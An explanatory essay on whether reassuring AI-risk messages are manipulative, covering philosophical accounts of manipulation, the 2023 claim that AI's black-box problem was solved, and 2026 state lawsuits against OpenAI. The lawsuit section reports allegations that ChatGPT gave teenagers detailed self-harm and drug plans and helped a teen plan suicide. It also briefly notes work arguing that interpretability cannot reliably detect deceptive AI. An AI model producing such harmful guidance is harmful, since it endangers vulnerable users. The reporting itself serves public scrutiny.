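# Are reassuring and dismissive messages about AI risk manipulative?

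## What manipulation is, and why reassurance is accused of it

For more than a decade, some AI researchers and company leaders have warned that advanced AI could escape human control and kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. Others, including investors, developers, officials and newspaper columnists, reply that the technology is safe, that nobody can stop it, that a pause would only give China the lead, or that the warnings are a hoax. Both camps want to persuade the public, and each accuses the other of manipulation.

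People who warn about AI risk are often accused of manipulating others through fear. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change belief or behaviour by arousing fear of a stated harm. But people can also try to influence an audience by lowering its concern. Here, a message is reassuring if it tries to do this by saying that a risk is small, solved or under control, and dismissive if it tries to do this by saying that the warning, or the person giving it, does not deserve a hearing. Whether and when such messages can be manipulative depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers have not agreed on.

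### The charge against the warnings

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Within days the heads of both companies and Elon Musk called for slower development. Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, but many commentators thought it was at least partly one.

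In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argued that a warning about AI can also be an advertisement. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, so the companies need to be selling something very powerful, and a machine that could end civilisation could presumably also do office work. He thought the doomsday talk helped the sale, "intentional or not".

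Richard Seymour made a similar case from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He used the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. Seymour did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of extinction suits firms facing public anger over data centres and AI in classrooms, whatever their executives believe.

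Other critics see the warnings as a grab for power. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accused executives of having "engineered" a panic while asking to set the rules for their own industry. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suggested that the American giants want to stop fighting one another and to be protected from Chinese competitors, and may have found a story that would get them both. On the right, Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, a column for the site Hot Air, called the warnings a "PsyOp" and a bid for an industry cartel too big to fail. He wrote that terrified people will do things they would normally recoil from. He also granted that AI brings real dangers, including hacking and fraud.

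Stoller and Strom allege that the fear of AI serves companies by design, while Serazio, Seymour and Lennard allege only that it has a convenient effect. In the best-known reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the accusations into hype, distraction and regulatory capture (the bending of regulation to suit the firms it governs), and called all three false. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or something comparably bad. He also pointed out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. This evidence makes it hard to believe that anyone invented the fear to sell shares,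 but it doesn't address Serazio's claim that a sincere fear may sell them too.

*The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, an article in The New Republic, aimed the charge at both alarming and reassuring messages. It discussed an essay in which Amodei warned of rogue AI, mass-casualty weapons and extreme concentrations of wealth. Seventeen days after he published it, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and the article called the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning. The article was just as critical of the reassuring claim that the people in charge are the responsible ones. It compared technologists who describe disruption as necessary for a better future to Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists through every disaster that all is for the best.

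Reassurance is profitable too. Customers are more willing to buy what they think is safe, and legislators have less reason to regulate a danger they believe is under control. If stirring emotion and making a profit were enough to show that someone who warns about AI is manipulative, the same would be true of many people who say there is nothing to fear.

### Bypassing, trickery, pressure, carelessness

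Philosophers usually place manipulation between coercion, which leaves people no reasonable choice, and rational persuasion, which offers them reasons. A rough definition is influence that is neither of these, but that also covers a great deal of harmless influence. Robert Noggle, who takes a side in the debate, surveys attempts at a better definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which he revised in March 2026.

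One old idea is that manipulators bypass reason. The stock example is a subliminal advertisement that, as people imagine it, makes viewers want a Coke without knowing why. Almost nothing in real life works like that, so Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a milder version in which the influence need only be hidden from its target. The usual objection is that a lot of manipulation happens in plain view. A teenager who nags for a phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Stretching the idea of bypassing reason to cover every non-rational influence includes too much, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does and a smart suit at a job interview.

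Noggle has defended a trickery account, which defines manipulation as trying to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator thinks is faulty. A belief is faulty if it is false, and an emotion is faulty if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also be faulty, when it is focused on what matters less. The account fits well when a mother sighs down the telephone until her son feels guilty about a holiday she knows he is entitled to take, and it fits Shakespeare's Iago even better. It fits less well when teenagers press a friend to smoke, since they need not deceive him about anything.

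Supporters of this account also disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle judges whether a belief or feeling is faulty by the manipulator's own standard, while others, such as Jason Hanna, say it must really be faulty. The choice matters a lot for AI, because people who have studied the subject for years still disagree about how dangerous it is. If an investor honestly thinks AI is safe and calms people about it, he is not manipulating them on Noggle's version, however wrong he turns out to be, but he might be on Hanna's.

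The pressure account fits peer pressure most naturally. Pressure here means moving someone by guilt, ridicule, urgency or the threat of disapproval, short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She is not convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Like the trickery account, the pressure account misses some cases. A card sharp who directs your eye to the wrong hand has manipulated you without pressuring you. Most defenders concede this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Some philosophers combine the two accounts and count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which covers the cases but doesn't explain why one word should fit both.

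*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a case that is a problem for both the bypassing and trickery accounts. A presidential candidate cares only about cutting greenhouse gases and knows that the voters do not. So she uses polls to find out which other policies are popular, argues for those, and wins. If her arguments are good and the policies are correct, the voters have reasoned properly from sound reasons to a sensible choice, yet she still seems to have manipulated them. Her attitude is at fault, because she would have argued the opposite if the polls had been different.

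Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* bases its account on that attitude. Klenk argues that manipulators don't care whether their method of influence helps the other person see reasons. They use whatever works, including good reasons, whereas an honest persuader would drop a method that didn't help the other person see reasons. Klenk compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. His everyday cases include people who sulk or charm simply to get their way, without any plan to mislead. Because manipulation on this view needs no plot, it fits Serazio's "intentional or not" better than trickery does.

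Klenk thinks his account leaves room for more than cold argument, because a picture or a show of feeling can also help someone recognise a reason. He accepts that his definition covers lovers and the parents of small children, and says that they often manipulate without doing wrong. A more practical worry is that the account depends on what a speaker would have said if something else had worked better. Outsiders seldom know that, unless private messages come to light or the speaker tells different audiences different stories.

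The philosophers Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both argue that no single set of conditions fits every case of manipulation. Anne Barnhill's advice is more useful for judging actual messages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggests identifying the particular feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem.

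### How true statements can manipulate

One such feature is silence. Gorin describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do. Both statements are true and equivalent, but the one he chose frightens her into "refusing" the treatment, as he hoped. A doctor who wanted her to accept could have used the same trick to calm her by giving the other figure.

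The patient in that example could do the subtraction, but more often the audience has no way to supply the missing fact. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) studies the most sympathetic version, in which the speaker is sincere. Anna wants to persuade Bob of a view on abortion that she believes and can defend. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, so she leaves them out to keep him from making that mistake. Breakey says that if Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to omit such facts, she has manipulated him, even though everything she said was true and her conclusion may be true too.

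Breakey limits the charge. Nobody can say everything, so a speaker with five minutes may use them on her strongest points. She may give some evidence more prominence, but she may not bury a fact in the fine print so that nobody notices it. A short format also stops being an excuse for someone who speaks on the same subject again and again, since she will at some point have had the time. The charge is weaker where everyone expects one side of the case, as a court does from a lawyer and a shopper does from a salesman. He considers newspaper opinion writers a less clear case, because they may have a plain ideological bent but nobody has hired them to defend a fixed thesis.

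His simplest check is what he calls a sunlight test. Would the method still work if the listener knew about it? Anna's would not.

A company spokeswoman would be in Anna's position if she sincerely thought a new model was safe and therefore left a troubling test result out of a public summary, expecting people to misread it. Her employer could reply that everybody knows a company speaks for itself. That is a good reply for a billboard but a much weaker one for a document presented as a safety report, because readers trust such a document on the understanding that it is reasonably complete. The broader term "misleading omission" means leaving out what the audience would think relevant, so that true statements give a false impression. It covers her case and less innocent ones.

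### The calming counterparts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative. In its examples, an imaginary man, Irving, uses them to get a woman, Tonya, to do what he wants. One tactic is to fix her attention on something she fears and heighten the fear. None is specifically about soothing her, but two of the more general ones cover it: understating the disadvantages of a choice, and putting her in an emotional state that makes the choice look more appropriate than it is. Several of Irving's tactics can be used either to alarm people about AI or to reassure them, as these invented examples show.

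| Tactic | Used to alarm | Used to calm |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating one side and playing down the other | Overstating what a system can do | Overstating what the safeguards can do |
| Working on a fear | Dwelling on the most lurid scenario because it grips | Talking people out of a fear they have reason to hold |
| Guilt trip | "You are betting your children's lives" | "Your delay keeps cures from the sick" |
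| Peer pressure | "Every serious scientist is frightened" | "Only cranks worry about this" |
| Making someone doubt their own judgment | "If you are calm, you have not understood" | "You have watched too many films" |

Nagging, sulking and threatening to end a friendship apply less well to public messages about AI risk, because these tactics exploit a personal relationship between two people.

None of the lines in the table is manipulative on its face. According to the encyclopedia entry, if Tonya means to do something seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her at all by making her feel guilty about it. Similarly, someone who says that delay costs lives may be pointing out a harm that ought to trouble people. A graphic warning about texting at the wheel likewise frightens drivers about as much as the danger warrants, and a pilot who tells nervous passengers that turbulence will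 not bring the aircraft down is calming them with the truth.

Most political examples in the literature involve fear. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the Daisy advertisement of 1964, in which a small child with a flower is followed by a nuclear explosion and a voice hinting that Barry Goldwater might start a war. People constantly cite it as manipulation, though Noggle finds it hard to say what was deceptive about its appeal to fear. Gorin describes officials who want a bill that will enrich their friends and tighten their hold on power. They scare the public first, and the bill passes with little opposition because frightened citizens give too much weight to anything labelled security. The case can be reversed so that the officials want to block a safety bill that would cost their friends money. They soothe the public first, and the bill dies because calm citizens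 give too little weight to a danger the officials know about. It would be odd to call only the first officials manipulators.

One real difference may be that reassurance is easier than a fear appeal to mistake for plain information. Reassurance often encourages people only to carry on as before, whereas a fear appeal usually comes with a request, such as for a vote, a law or a donation, that puts them on their guard.

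### Five questions

Barnhill's advice suggests a way to handle particular messages without first settling the definition. Each account picks out something that can go wrong between a speaker and an audience, and each of those things becomes a question to put to a message, whichever way it pushes:

1. Is the claim false or misleading?
2. Does the speaker believe it, or care whether it is true?
3. Does the audience know who is speaking and who pays?
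4. Does the message offer reasons or apply pressure?
5. Does the calm or fear it produces fit the speaker's evidence?

These criteria are a working test, not an agreed definition. A message can fail one of them and still be honest, and no set number of failures makes it manipulative.

The question about truth comes from the trickery account. It includes the word "misleading" to cover the omissions that Breakey adds, because a fact-check that looked only for false sentences would have cleared both Anna and the doctor. Sincerity matters on the trickery account because Noggle judges manipulators by their own standards. Klenk's work explains the second half of the question about sincerity, because a speaker who has never asked himself whether his claim is true cannot defend himself by saying he did not know it was false.

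Disclosure answers the worry about hidden influence. The journalist Casey Newton (2026) began *The AI safety vibe shift*, a column about Coxon's resignation, by telling readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The tie may still affect what he writes, but readers can allow for it. Breakey's point about expectations also applies here, because an audience that knows it is listening to an advocate can look for the other side.

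The fourth question restates the pressure account. The answer often depends on the proportion of pressure to argument, as in a speech with two arguments and twenty insults.

The last question applies Noggle's idea that an emotion can be faulty, but judges the emotion by the evidence the speaker has. If it used the true level of danger instead, nobody could apply it until that level was established. An executive who privately puts the chance of disaster at one in ten and tells the public there is nothing to worry about fails this test, even if the disaster never comes. An engineer who calmed people on the strength of careful tests has not manipulated anyone, even if the tests turn out to have missed something. Keith Dowding, a political theorist whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, sets a similar rule for democratic debate, that speakers should not appeal to reasons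 they do not accept or to emotions they do not share.

Even if a message is manipulative, the speaker may not have done wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and most people would forgive him. Breakey likewise leaves open that rare, urgent and high-stakes circumstances might excuse suppressing evidence. That exception is dangerously broad in the AI debate, because anyone who expects extinction, expects AI to cure cancer or fears a Chinese victory can claim it.

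### Lying, honest error, puffery and conflicts of interest

People who accuse a speaker of manipulation often mean that he lied, saying something he believed to be false to make others believe it. On the trickery account, lying is a special case of manipulation, and it is easy to condemn once somebody has found out what the speaker believed. But the doctor in the 10 per cent example did not lie, so a speaker who is cleared of lying may still have manipulated his audience.

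By contrast, an honest error is a false claim made by someone who believes it and has taken some care. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) wrote that he thought the insiders meant every word of the September warnings, but that their belief is no reason for the rest of us to share it. A critic can therefore reject a warning completely without accusing anyone of bad faith, and people who reassure deserve the same allowance. It is harder to say how much care a speaker must take for an error to count as honest. On Klenk's account, honest error shades into manipulation when the speaker takes too little care.

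In advertising, puffery means boasts so vague or inflated that no sensible buyer relies on them, such as "the best coffee in the world." John Kenneth Galbraith thought advertising in general manufactured desires, while Robert Arrington argued that it very seldom manipulates anyone. Puffery is the mildest kind of advertising because the audience discounts it. A chatbot maker that promises to change your life is puffing, but if it says its product is safe for children, parents may act on the claim instead of discounting it.

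A conflict of interest means that a speaker has something to gain, not that he is insincere or wrong. Amodei had such a conflict, since Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after he published his essay. Newton wrote that AI companies make flawed messengers because they can be suspected of marketing, shifting blame and seeking friendly regulation, but he still urged his readers to take their warnings seriously. An investor who says that AI is safe is in the same position as an executive who says that it is deadly. His shares are a good reason to check his claim, but they don't show that it is false.

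## The claim that AI's "black box" problem had been solved

At the end of October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the US government to develop tests and approval guidelines for AI models. Within days the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, published an open letter to him in defence of open-source AI. Colin McNamara, an engineer who signed the letter, directed readers to it on 3 November in a blog post, *Open Source AI* (2023).

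One sentence of the letter later became notorious. In it, the firm said that advocates of safety guidelines often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can see the logic behind their conclusions. The firm then said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which ensured "the integrity of open-source code models".

The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta; John Carmack, a programmer who runs an AI start-up; and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* on the If Anyone Builds It site. The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI. The Press Herald also named the heads of the software companies Replit, Mistral and Shopify. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, signed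 too. Andreessen had published a manifesto for faster technology the month before.

The firm sent the sentence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots. On 6 December Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim to a US Senate forum on AI risk. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) worded it a little more strongly: "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

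### Why the argument needed it

The firm wanted fewer rules, especially for open-source AI. Casado told the Press Herald that making companies report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Horowitz later told Axios that parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024).

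Open-source programmers publish their code for anyone to read, change and reuse. In his Senate statement, Casado argued that this makes software safer because thousands or even millions of people can check each line for flaws. He concluded that such scrutiny makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

Nobody writes an AI model line by line, which is the obvious objection to comparing open models with ordinary open software. A company that releases an open model mainly releases a file of billions of numbers, and people can study those numbers for a long time without noticing a flaw. The firm answered this objection by claiming that researchers had solved the "black box" problem. Its comparison depended on that claim, because outsiders could inspect an open model much as they inspect an open program only if the claim was true.

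A better argument would have been that openness helps people work on the black box problem, even though it doesn't solve it, because outsiders can study the inside of a model only if they have its numbers. The State of AI reported that in 2026 the firm signed another open letter, alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the signatories say that open models let many people "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards". This argument doesn't depend on the 2023 claim, because people can test what a model does without being able to read its reasoning.

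### What researchers could see inside a model

Engineers build a neural network by setting up a structure and letting an automatic training process adjust the numbers in it until the outputs are good. Anyone with the file can read every number and follow every multiplication, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean and why they lead to one answer rather than another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on this problem, describes the task as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

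The field had made real progress by the time of the letter. In October 2023 a team at Anthropic reported that it had split the activity of 512 artificial neurons in a toy one-layer language model into several thousand patterns. Many had a recognisable subject, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences. But commercial chatbots were vastly larger, and a list of the subjects a model responds to doesn't explain how it reaches a conclusion. Six months later, members of Anthropic's interpretability team still called theirs "a small field" in *Circuits Updates* (2024). They asked readers to treat the results there like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting.

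A demonstration from late 2024 illustrates what success looked like even a year after the letter. Language models of the time often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts how researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked at which parts of a small open model were most active when it made this mistake. Some of those parts related to the attacks of 11 September, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model got the answer right.

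Yudkowsky applauded, because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought so directly. He also pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He and Soares say that the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have explained what every number in it meant.

Casado's version of the claim used the word "explainable", so he may have meant only that a chatbot will explain its answers when asked. But when people asked models about 9.11, the models kept defending the wrong answer, and users could not have learned about the Bible verses from those explanations.

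Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Both worked for companies that would have had good reason to announce a solution if there had been one.

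Specialists still described the problem as unsolved in 2025, when more than twenty of them, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accuses the industry of exaggerating the mystery but accepts that he was right about the network's inner workings.

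In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Nanda called models "mysterious black boxes", but he also told the host, Robert Wiblin, that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that current approaches were unlikely to yield highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. The methods make errors, researchers have no known correct answers to compare their findings with, and it is very hard to prove that a model is not deceiving anyone. Still, Nanda isn't a pessimist about the field, and he wanted to use these methods as one safeguard among several.

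Even a complete solution to the black box problem today would not make the 2023 claim true. AI research has moved quickly since then, and interpretability may look different by the end of 2026.

### Admissions without a correction

When people challenged Carmack about the letter, he replied that he "hadn't proofread" it and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also conceded under questioning that the claim was untrue, according to *If Anyone Builds It* and *Lies and deception* (2024), an article that the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote about the firm's lobbying.

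Both admissions trace back to a post on X in which Lovely collected them. Carmack's survives in his own words, which leave little doubt. The evidence about Casado is somewhat weaker, since both accounts paraphrase him and come from critics of the firm. *Lies and deception* asked Casado and the firm for comment, but neither responded.

A retraction on social media doesn't reach the officials who received the original claim. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory has contacted the American or British government to correct the claim. The copy of Casado's statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website has no correction. *Lies and deception* reported that Casado still had the claim pinned on Twitter several months after retracting it.

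The claim may not have done much harm in Britain. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), a summary of the Lords committee's report, still includes the worry that people are building machines that "will exceed our understanding and control".

### A lie, carelessness or a misreading

*Lies and deception* calls the claim a lie. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024) that the firm either didn't understand the basics of the field it was investing in or was committing perjury. Carmack's reply suggests that he put his name to a technical claim without checking it, and didn't much mind when he learned it was false. This is different from planning to deceive people and from looking closely and getting it wrong, and it is very close to what Frankfurt called bullshit.

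Carelessness could explain the firm's conduct too. In the Senate statement, Casado said that the American economy's gains from AI depend "critically on whether AI is developed by companies within the U.S." The same passage appears in Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* for the Lords, with "U.K." in place of "U.S." The two versions are compatible, since each country may well gain most from its own companies, but they suggest that someone was adapting a stock text for each government. An unchecked sentence can easily be carried over in that process. However, someone reworded the black box sentence for the Senate, so at least one person at the firm looked at it again and kept the claim.

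*Lies and deception* gives another reason for suspicion by noting that the firm's mistakes tended to favour its own side. In 2024 the firm fought SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, claiming that it would make developers prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for certain dangerous purposes. The bill required only "reasonable assurance", and stated that this did not mean full certainty. A run of convenient errors makes an innocent slip less likely, but it doesn't prove that the firm lied, because people who don't care whether a claim is true also tend to keep the claims that help them.

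Some AI safety researchers considered a third explanation, that their own field had misled the firm. They debated this online after Anthropic announced in May 2024 that it had found interpretable patterns in one of its large commercial models. One researcher said that if politicians believe the problem is solved, the field has to ask where they got the idea. He thought that confident headlines about results probably contributed, and that scientists should write defensively, with possible misuse in mind. Others thought this was unfair to Anthropic. One replied that its team may have oversold the work's benefits for safety but had been clear that the problem was far from solved. Chris Olah, who led the research, had told the New York Times that many challenges remained. Another commenter said that the firm had simply lied to governments and that hype had nothing to do with it. The first researcher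 largely accepted the criticism, though he still thought defensive writing was reasonable to ask for.

The dates weaken the case against the researchers. The 2024 announcement came six months after the letter, so it can't have misled the people who wrote it, though the toy-model results of October 2023 could have. Amodei has written that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody would ever see inside these systems, so an investor who heard that this was changing might have concluded that the problem was solved. But that is a large mistake for a firm with good access to experts, who could easily have corrected it.

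The evidence best fits carelessness in Carmack's case. It doesn't rule out that the firm lied in November 2023, and nobody has produced a private message that would settle the question. Whether the firm lied or was careless matters under Noggle's trickery account, where it manipulated its readers only if it thought the claim was false. The distinction matters much less under Klenk's account, where indifference is enough. If Casado withdrew the claim but then left it pinned, as reported, he can't excuse keeping it up as an honest error.

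The firm does better on disclosure. It signed its own letter, and officials could hardly have mistaken an investor for a neutral adviser. It has since spent heavily on political campaigns against AI regulation. The other signatures are more of a problem, because an official who couldn't judge the technical claim might reasonably have relied on LeCun's or Carmack's name without knowing that Carmack had not proofread the text.

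The sentence offers a false reason but doesn't put pressure on anyone. Its reassurance also went well beyond the evidence, since the firm cited no result that came close to supporting it. Casado's claim about the black box didn't meet the standard he had set in his own Senate statement, which opened by complaining that people predict the end of humanity "with minimal or no data" and asked for "factual, data-driven analysis rather than speculative fears".

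### An unusually easy case

Few disputes about reassurance are this easy to judge. The firm made a claim about the present, which can be checked now, unlike a forecast that AI will not cause a catastrophe. The firm's exact words are on record, specialists inside and outside the AI companies agree that the claim was wrong, and one of the signatories has said so himself.

For the same reason, the case is weak evidence about reassurance in general. It concerns one claim by one firm. The firm's other main argument, that heavy rules would protect the largest companies from competition, doesn't depend on whether the black box problem has been solved. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI laboratory, made that argument to the Press Herald in the same month. *Lies and deception* itself names two writers, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, who criticised SB 1047 in good faith.

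Opacity alone does not make a technology dangerous. Doctors used anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, relying on careful observation of their effects on patients. Somebody could defend AI in the same way, by pointing to how models behave in tests while admitting that nobody fully understands what happens inside them.

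## Lawsuits over OpenAI's statements that ChatGPT is safe

Consumer protection law forbids deceptive selling, so a company that reassures its own customers takes a legal risk that Andreessen Horowitz didn't take when it reassured governments. In 2026 several American states sued OpenAI under that law. They say the company told the public that ChatGPT was safe when it knew, or should have known, otherwise.

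Florida sued first, on 1 June. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accused five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive trade practices, negligence and creating a public nuisance, among other things. It also accused the companies of fraud. News From The States reported that the 83-page document opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's material on parental controls that includes the words "Built with safety in mind". The state's lawyers reply "Not so" in the first numbered paragraph.

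On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers worked on. The main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe when they were harmful. All but Arizona's attorney general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also notes that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

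Much of what follows is allegation rather than established fact. Florida's lawyers say they have personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and allege everything else "upon information and belief". Much of the rest comes from press reports, especially an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman, and from earlier lawsuits by injured users or bereaved families.

### What OpenAI said and what Florida says it knew

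Florida's fraud claim relies mainly on a sentence OpenAI posted on LinkedIn: "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the free version of ChatGPT didn't check ages, and the paid version asked for an age without verifying it. Parents could get alerts only if they and their child had linked their accounts, and then only in "limited situations". The state also cites a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then a detailed plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The complaint also cites the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan his death.

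The same evidence is relevant to "Built with safety in mind". But Raine died, and the Center published its test, before OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, so both are better evidence about the product before that change than about claims OpenAI made after it. Florida responds that the controls are voluntary, so a child whose account isn't linked to a parent's gets little from them.

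OpenAI also says on its website that safety is "core to our mission". Florida's case against this statement relies on the company's internal conduct. OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on controlling much more capable AI. The state alleges that the team got 1 or 2 per cent, mostly on old machines with the worst chips, before OpenAI dissolved it. Jan Leike, who had led the team, left in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

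Florida makes a similar allegation about GPT-4o, the model that Raine used. OpenAI allegedly moved the launch to the day before a Google release, cut months of safety testing to one week, and went ahead after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this is damning about OpenAI's priorities, but it is harder to connect to anything a customer read. The state accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, but it quotes no advertisement that says so. Its closest example is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rulebook for testing dangerous capabilities, which few parents are likely to have read.

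The fourth statement is from Altman, who said at the TED conference in April 2025 that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them into the world "while the stakes are relatively low". Florida replies that the stakes were not low, and notes that he said this on the day Raine died. The date can't show what Altman knew when he spoke. Better evidence is a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4, given unsafe input, might produce "advice on committing crimes".

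Florida treats that report as proof that OpenAI had known about the danger for years. But OpenAI had published the report, so it is also evidence that the company disclosed the danger. Breakey distinguishes between giving a fact less prominence and burying it in the fine print, and this disclosure is close to the line between the two. A parent who saw the LinkedIn post would have had no reason to look for a technical report.

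The last example is about reliability. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Florida says the advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and cites an international study in which chatbots got about 45 per cent of questions about the news wrong in some way. Unreliability becomes a safety problem when people ask about their health. In another study the state cites, two users described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. OpenAI can point out that the chat window warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

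The October complaints make many of the same allegations. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI of a "façade of safety" made up of the computing pledge, the company's largely abandoned non-profit status and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Nebraska's attorney general is relying on a law about designing online services for children and two laws against deceptive or unfair trade.

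### How a court decides whether a claim is deceptive

Florida courts define a deceptive act as a representation, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national law against deceptive trade, set out a very similar test in a 1983 policy statement. Florida's legislature has told judges to give the FTC's interpretations great weight.

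Judges look at the impression that the whole message leaves. An advertisement can deceive even if every sentence in it is true, and a correction in small print may not fix that. If the seller is addressing a particular group, judges consider how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. An ordinary parent might take "helps keep teens safe by default" to mean that OpenAI has switched on some protections for teenagers. Another might take it to mean that a 14-year-old can use ChatGPT alone without serious danger. The first reading is much easier for OpenAI to defend, and the word "helps" supports it. Florida needs a court to accept a reading closer to the second.

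The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect people's decisions about the product. Florida should be able to show this easily where children are concerned, since any parent would want to know whether a chatbot might encourage self-harm. It is much less clear that anyone chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The company's state of mind matters more for the penalty, which in Florida can reach $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation can be wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. Fraud is harder to prove, because courts normally want evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT isn't safe for teenagers, but proving only that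 it should have known may not be enough for the fraud claim.

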